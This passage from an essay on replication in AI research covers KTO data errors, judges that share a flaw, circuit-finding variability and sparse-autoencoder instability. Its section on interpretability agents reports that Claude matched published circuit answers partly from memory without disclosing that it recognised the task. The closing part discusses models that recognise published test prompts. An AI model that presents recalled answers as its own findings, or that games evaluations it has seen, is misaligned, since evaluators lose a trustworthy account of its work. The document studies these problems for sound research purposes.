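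The exception was that some models continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 2,240 transcripts (20.3%), all but 5 of them from models trained with KTO, a method that uses examples of good and bad answers. An average of 11.2% of the training examples in the KTO data had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment in the paper. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged answers fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

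Resampling showed only that this behavior was real. The evidence about its cause came from the faulty data and from the retraining, which removed both the suspected cause and the behavior.

The researchers suggest that the rare behaviors may be accidents of sampling instead of side effects of training. That is plausible, because a program that reads 11,060 answers will find about 55 examples of something that happens once in 200. But a rate of 0.5% could still be a side effect if the rate before training was 0.05%. Because the rates are so low, telling the two apart would require thousands of answers from the model before training and thousands from after.

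### A second test of 1,000 rules

In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed rules, 40 of the 50 true rules and about 47 of the 950 false ones passed a test at the 5% level. Suppose a second experimenter tests those 87 rules on independent data with the same threshold and the same power of 0.8. About 32 true rules (40 × 0.8) and 2 false ones (47 × 0.05) pass again. The share of true rules among those that pass rises from 46% after the first test to 93% after the second.

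The second round takes only 87 tests instead of another 1,000. Madras and colleagues checked every reported rule with 100 new queries for a similar purpose.

However, 18 of the 50 true rules are now missing, including 8 that passed the first test but failed the second. So about 15% of the roughly 53 rules that "failed to replicate" are true.

The calculation assumes that a false rule has only a 5% chance of passing again. This is wrong if both tests share a flaw. Suppose 100 of the 950 false rules are about flattery, and the judge model mistakes politeness for flattery. With this judge, those rules pass 80% of the time, just as true ones do:

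| | True rules | Other false rules | False rules about flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 850 | 100 |
| Pass the first test | 40 | 43 | 80 |
| Also pass a second test with the same judge | 32 | 2 | 64 |
| Also pass a second test with a judge that doesn't make this mistake | 32 | 2 | 4 |

If both tests use the same judge, about two-thirds of the rules that pass twice are false. A third test with that judge would leave 26 true rules and 51 false ones, which is no better. A shared set of prompts can cause the same problem, for instance if every French request asks for a "detailed" recipe.

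In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) proved a related result about ordinary prediction models. They train two models with the same algorithm on separate data and check how much of each pattern in the first reappears in the second. In French car insurance data, the second model reproduced 78% of the strongest pattern, which involved a vehicle's age and brand, but only 3% of the fifth strongest, which involved age and region. But the algorithm itself can put the same pattern into both models, and that pattern will pass a test of what fraction reappears, however faint it is, so Gao and Sun also require a minimum strength. That minimum wouldn't remove the flattery rules, because a judge's mistakes can create a large false effect.

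A careful reviewer might notice the flaw beforehand, but language models aren't yet reliable reviewers. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published papers and made a second version of each with one added flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. They showed models each pair in both orders. The best models chose the sound version both times for about 78% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy, and they estimate that only 86% of the pairs are valid, so the models may do better on ordinary flaws. Models sometimes said they preferred a flawed plan because it followed common practice, as reusing an established set of prompts does.

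### An agent that matched the published answers

Published findings can also be used to evaluate a discovery agent, on the assumption that an agent seems to be doing good research if it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested this assumption on circuits. A circuit is a subnetwork that performs a particular task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Many of its components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

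The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and received the components of circuits from six published analyses. For each component, it wrote down several hypotheses, chose experiments, and revised the hypotheses based on the results, using about 14 tool calls on average. It then grouped components that seemed to have the same function. GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with the experts'.

The agent looked competitive, although it seldom matched the experts perfectly. A simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and couldn't choose any experiments did about as well. But the researchers found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

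Claude already knew at least one of the answers. When asked about the Mary and John circuit without any experiments, it listed the individual attention heads and what each one does. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. Claude's knowledge was easy to miss because it never mentioned during the analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. For another task, Claude could guess an account close to the published one.

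To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed at first but dropped substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so the agent relied at least partly on the evidence. With fewer shuffled results, accuracy may have held up either because the agent used its memory to compensate or because it could still see the pattern.

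The answer key also had errors, or at least ambiguities. One paper called a head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The researchers checked 150 varied texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that pointed this out would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

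A match with the published answer is weak evidence that an agent did the research if it could easily have matched without doing it. Suppose an agent that reasons from its experiments matches the published answer 80% of the time, and one that relies on memory and guesswork matches it 70% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the agent reasoned from its experiments by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. If the second agent matched only 10% of the time, as it might on an unpublished circuit, a match would multiply the odds by 8.

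### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. The researchers first swap the weights that determine where each head attends and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change. They then do the same with the weights that determine what information each head passes on. They define the distance between the heads as the average of the two changes.

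A good grouping puts heads with short distances together. The silhouette score measures this. If a head's average distance is a to the other heads in its group and b to those in the nearest other group, its score is

(b − a) / the larger of a and b.

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

Across five tasks, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on average, the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' between 0.02 and 0.21. The test separates the experts' groups from random ones without using the experts' explanations, and a memorized answer scores high only if it fits the model. But the test doesn't evaluate the agent's explanations, so an agent that correctly grouped the heads that copy names but described them as detecting verbs would get the same score. The researchers call the method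 a proof of concept.

### One circuit, thousands of analyses

All these comparisons start from a circuit that has already been found, but finding one involves many choices. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the data or settings produce very different circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how this affects anyone who must report how a model works, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

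Mahale used GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task. He varied the search method, the way of switching off connections, the altered prompts used for comparison, the evaluation metric, the rule for choosing the circuit's size, the prompt wording and the random seed. He took every option from published software. He registered the plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

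The plan had 18,480 specifications. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. For more than half of those, the size rule found no acceptable circuit. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly uses and how large it is.

The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements. If N specifications produce several statements, and n of them produce a particular one, then

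flip rate = 1 − (the sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1)).

For ten specifications that split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements, the flip rate is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90 = 0.69. Mahale's flip rate was 0.73, and the maximum for the nine statements that occurred is about 0.89. The most common statement, with 41% of the specifications, was that the behavior is mainly in the early layers. The next, with 28%, was that it is in the late layers.

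Making everyone use the same option for one of the choices helped surprisingly little:

| Choice everyone makes the same way | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Evaluation metric | 0.59 |
| Way of switching off connections | 0.70 |
| Search method | 0.70 |
| Rule for circuit size | 0.71 |
| Altered prompts | 0.71 |
| Prompt wording | 0.72 |
| Random seed, which picks the prompts | 0.73 |

The headline flip rate is partly due to differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and it isn't surprising that a tiny circuit and a huge one get different descriptions. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 0.27. That average combines rates of 0.34 to 0.58 for circuits of up to 2,000 connections with a rate of zero for the largest ones. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 0.42, so the analyses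 did find something about the model.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller version of it for Pythia-160M, including what would count as a failure to replicate, but hadn't run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Features that depend on the seed

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem even when the method stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed that sets their starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the two as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 30% of the features were shared for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for the much smaller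 Pythia-160M. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

A high explanation score doesn't show that another training run would produce the same feature. One feature without a counterpart was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1.

These percentages depend a lot on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders at each of three settings for a small Pythia model. With 64 features active at a time, 64% of the features appeared in all three runs. With 128 it was 56%, and with 256 only about 3%. Most features were hardly ever active at the 256 setting, but even among the others, only about 16% were stable. The researchers could predict fairly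 well from a single run which features would reappear, which could save the compute needed for extra runs.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. A typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, and much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also lay in roughly the same region of the network's activations in every run. The seed seems to change how an autoencoder divides up that region, much as two sets of axes can describe the same plane. A claim about the region may therefore replicate even if a claim about one of its features doesn't.

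### Can different explanations all be right?

Many researchers would say that different explanations needn't conflict. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts people start with and how they want to use the explanation. "French recipes are longer because they have more steps" and "French recipes are longer because of the model's training data" can both be true, because they answer different questions. But "more steps" and "more words in each step" are rival answers to the same question, and researchers can decide between them by counting the steps and the words in each.

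In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) similarly define two explanations as incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations. They trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and tested every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. So incompatible explanations can pass the same standard tests, at least in networks this small.

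The best evidence for compatibility comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The models in this study had to copy a sequence, producing D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that used two mechanisms, which makes the lack of one in the Pythia models more convincing.

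Mahale checked whether this could explain his own results. If his circuits were versions of one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same examples, but their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.015. This is good evidence that many of them aren't interchangeable. It is weaker evidence about the large circuits, which were right about 95% of the time and so could disagree only about a few errors. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Makou and colleagues changed the words but not the method, while Mahale changed both.

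Even "early layers" and "late layers" may be partly compatible. In the published account of the Mary and John circuit, early heads detect which name appears twice and late heads copy the other name to the end, so each statement could describe half of the mechanism. But someone who had only one of the statements would wrongly predict the effect of switching off the other half.

Anyone who says two explanations are compatible should be able to combine them and predict the result of a new experiment. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached opposite conclusions about one mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right and that their methods had prevented a direct comparison. Before that study, readers could not tell whether the conflict was real.

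### What other teams need

Another team can repeat an experiment only if the first team published enough detail. For a behavioral rule, that starts with the items in Vaccaro's preregistration template, such as the full prompts, the exact model version and the sampling settings. The report should also include:

- the rule, the inputs it covers, the baseline and the smallest effect that matters
- how many candidate rules the search considered and how it chose this one
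- the instructions given to any model that wrote prompts
- every answer, including refusals, errors and answers left out of the analysis
- the judge model's label for each answer, plus any human labels
- the code, random seeds and software versions
- the training data and weights of any model the team trained
- the result that would count as a failure to replicate

The answers and labels matter most when a company withdraws a model. Other teams can still rerun the code and try a different judge on the saved answers, but they can't resample or test new prompts. Haklay and colleagues studied models that anyone can download, so another team can repeat the swaps indefinitely. But their agent and judge ran on commercial models, so nobody will be able to repeat the agent's investigation exactly once the companies withdraw those models.

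A silent change is harder to handle, because the product's name stays the same. A team can send a fixed set of reference prompts at the start and end of a study and publish the answers. Later teams can send the same prompts before they begin. Comparing the answers reveals only fairly large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a behavior's rate from 60% to 50%, a team needs about 390 independent answers each time. If the answers have changed, a failed replication no longer counts clearly against the original finding.

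When a new version of a model comes out, researchers should test the rule on both versions while the old one is still available. If the rule holds for the old version and fails for the new one, the model has changed. If it fails for both, the original finding was probably wrong. Results like these are often too small for their own paper. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post them, including failed replications, next to the work they test.

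If a team publishes every prompt, later models may train on the paper and recognize the experiment, as Claude recognized the Mary and John circuit. The team can reduce this risk by keeping a random subset of its prompts private and sharing them only with people who want to repeat the study. If a new model behaves differently on the published prompts than on the private ones, it has probably seen the published ones.
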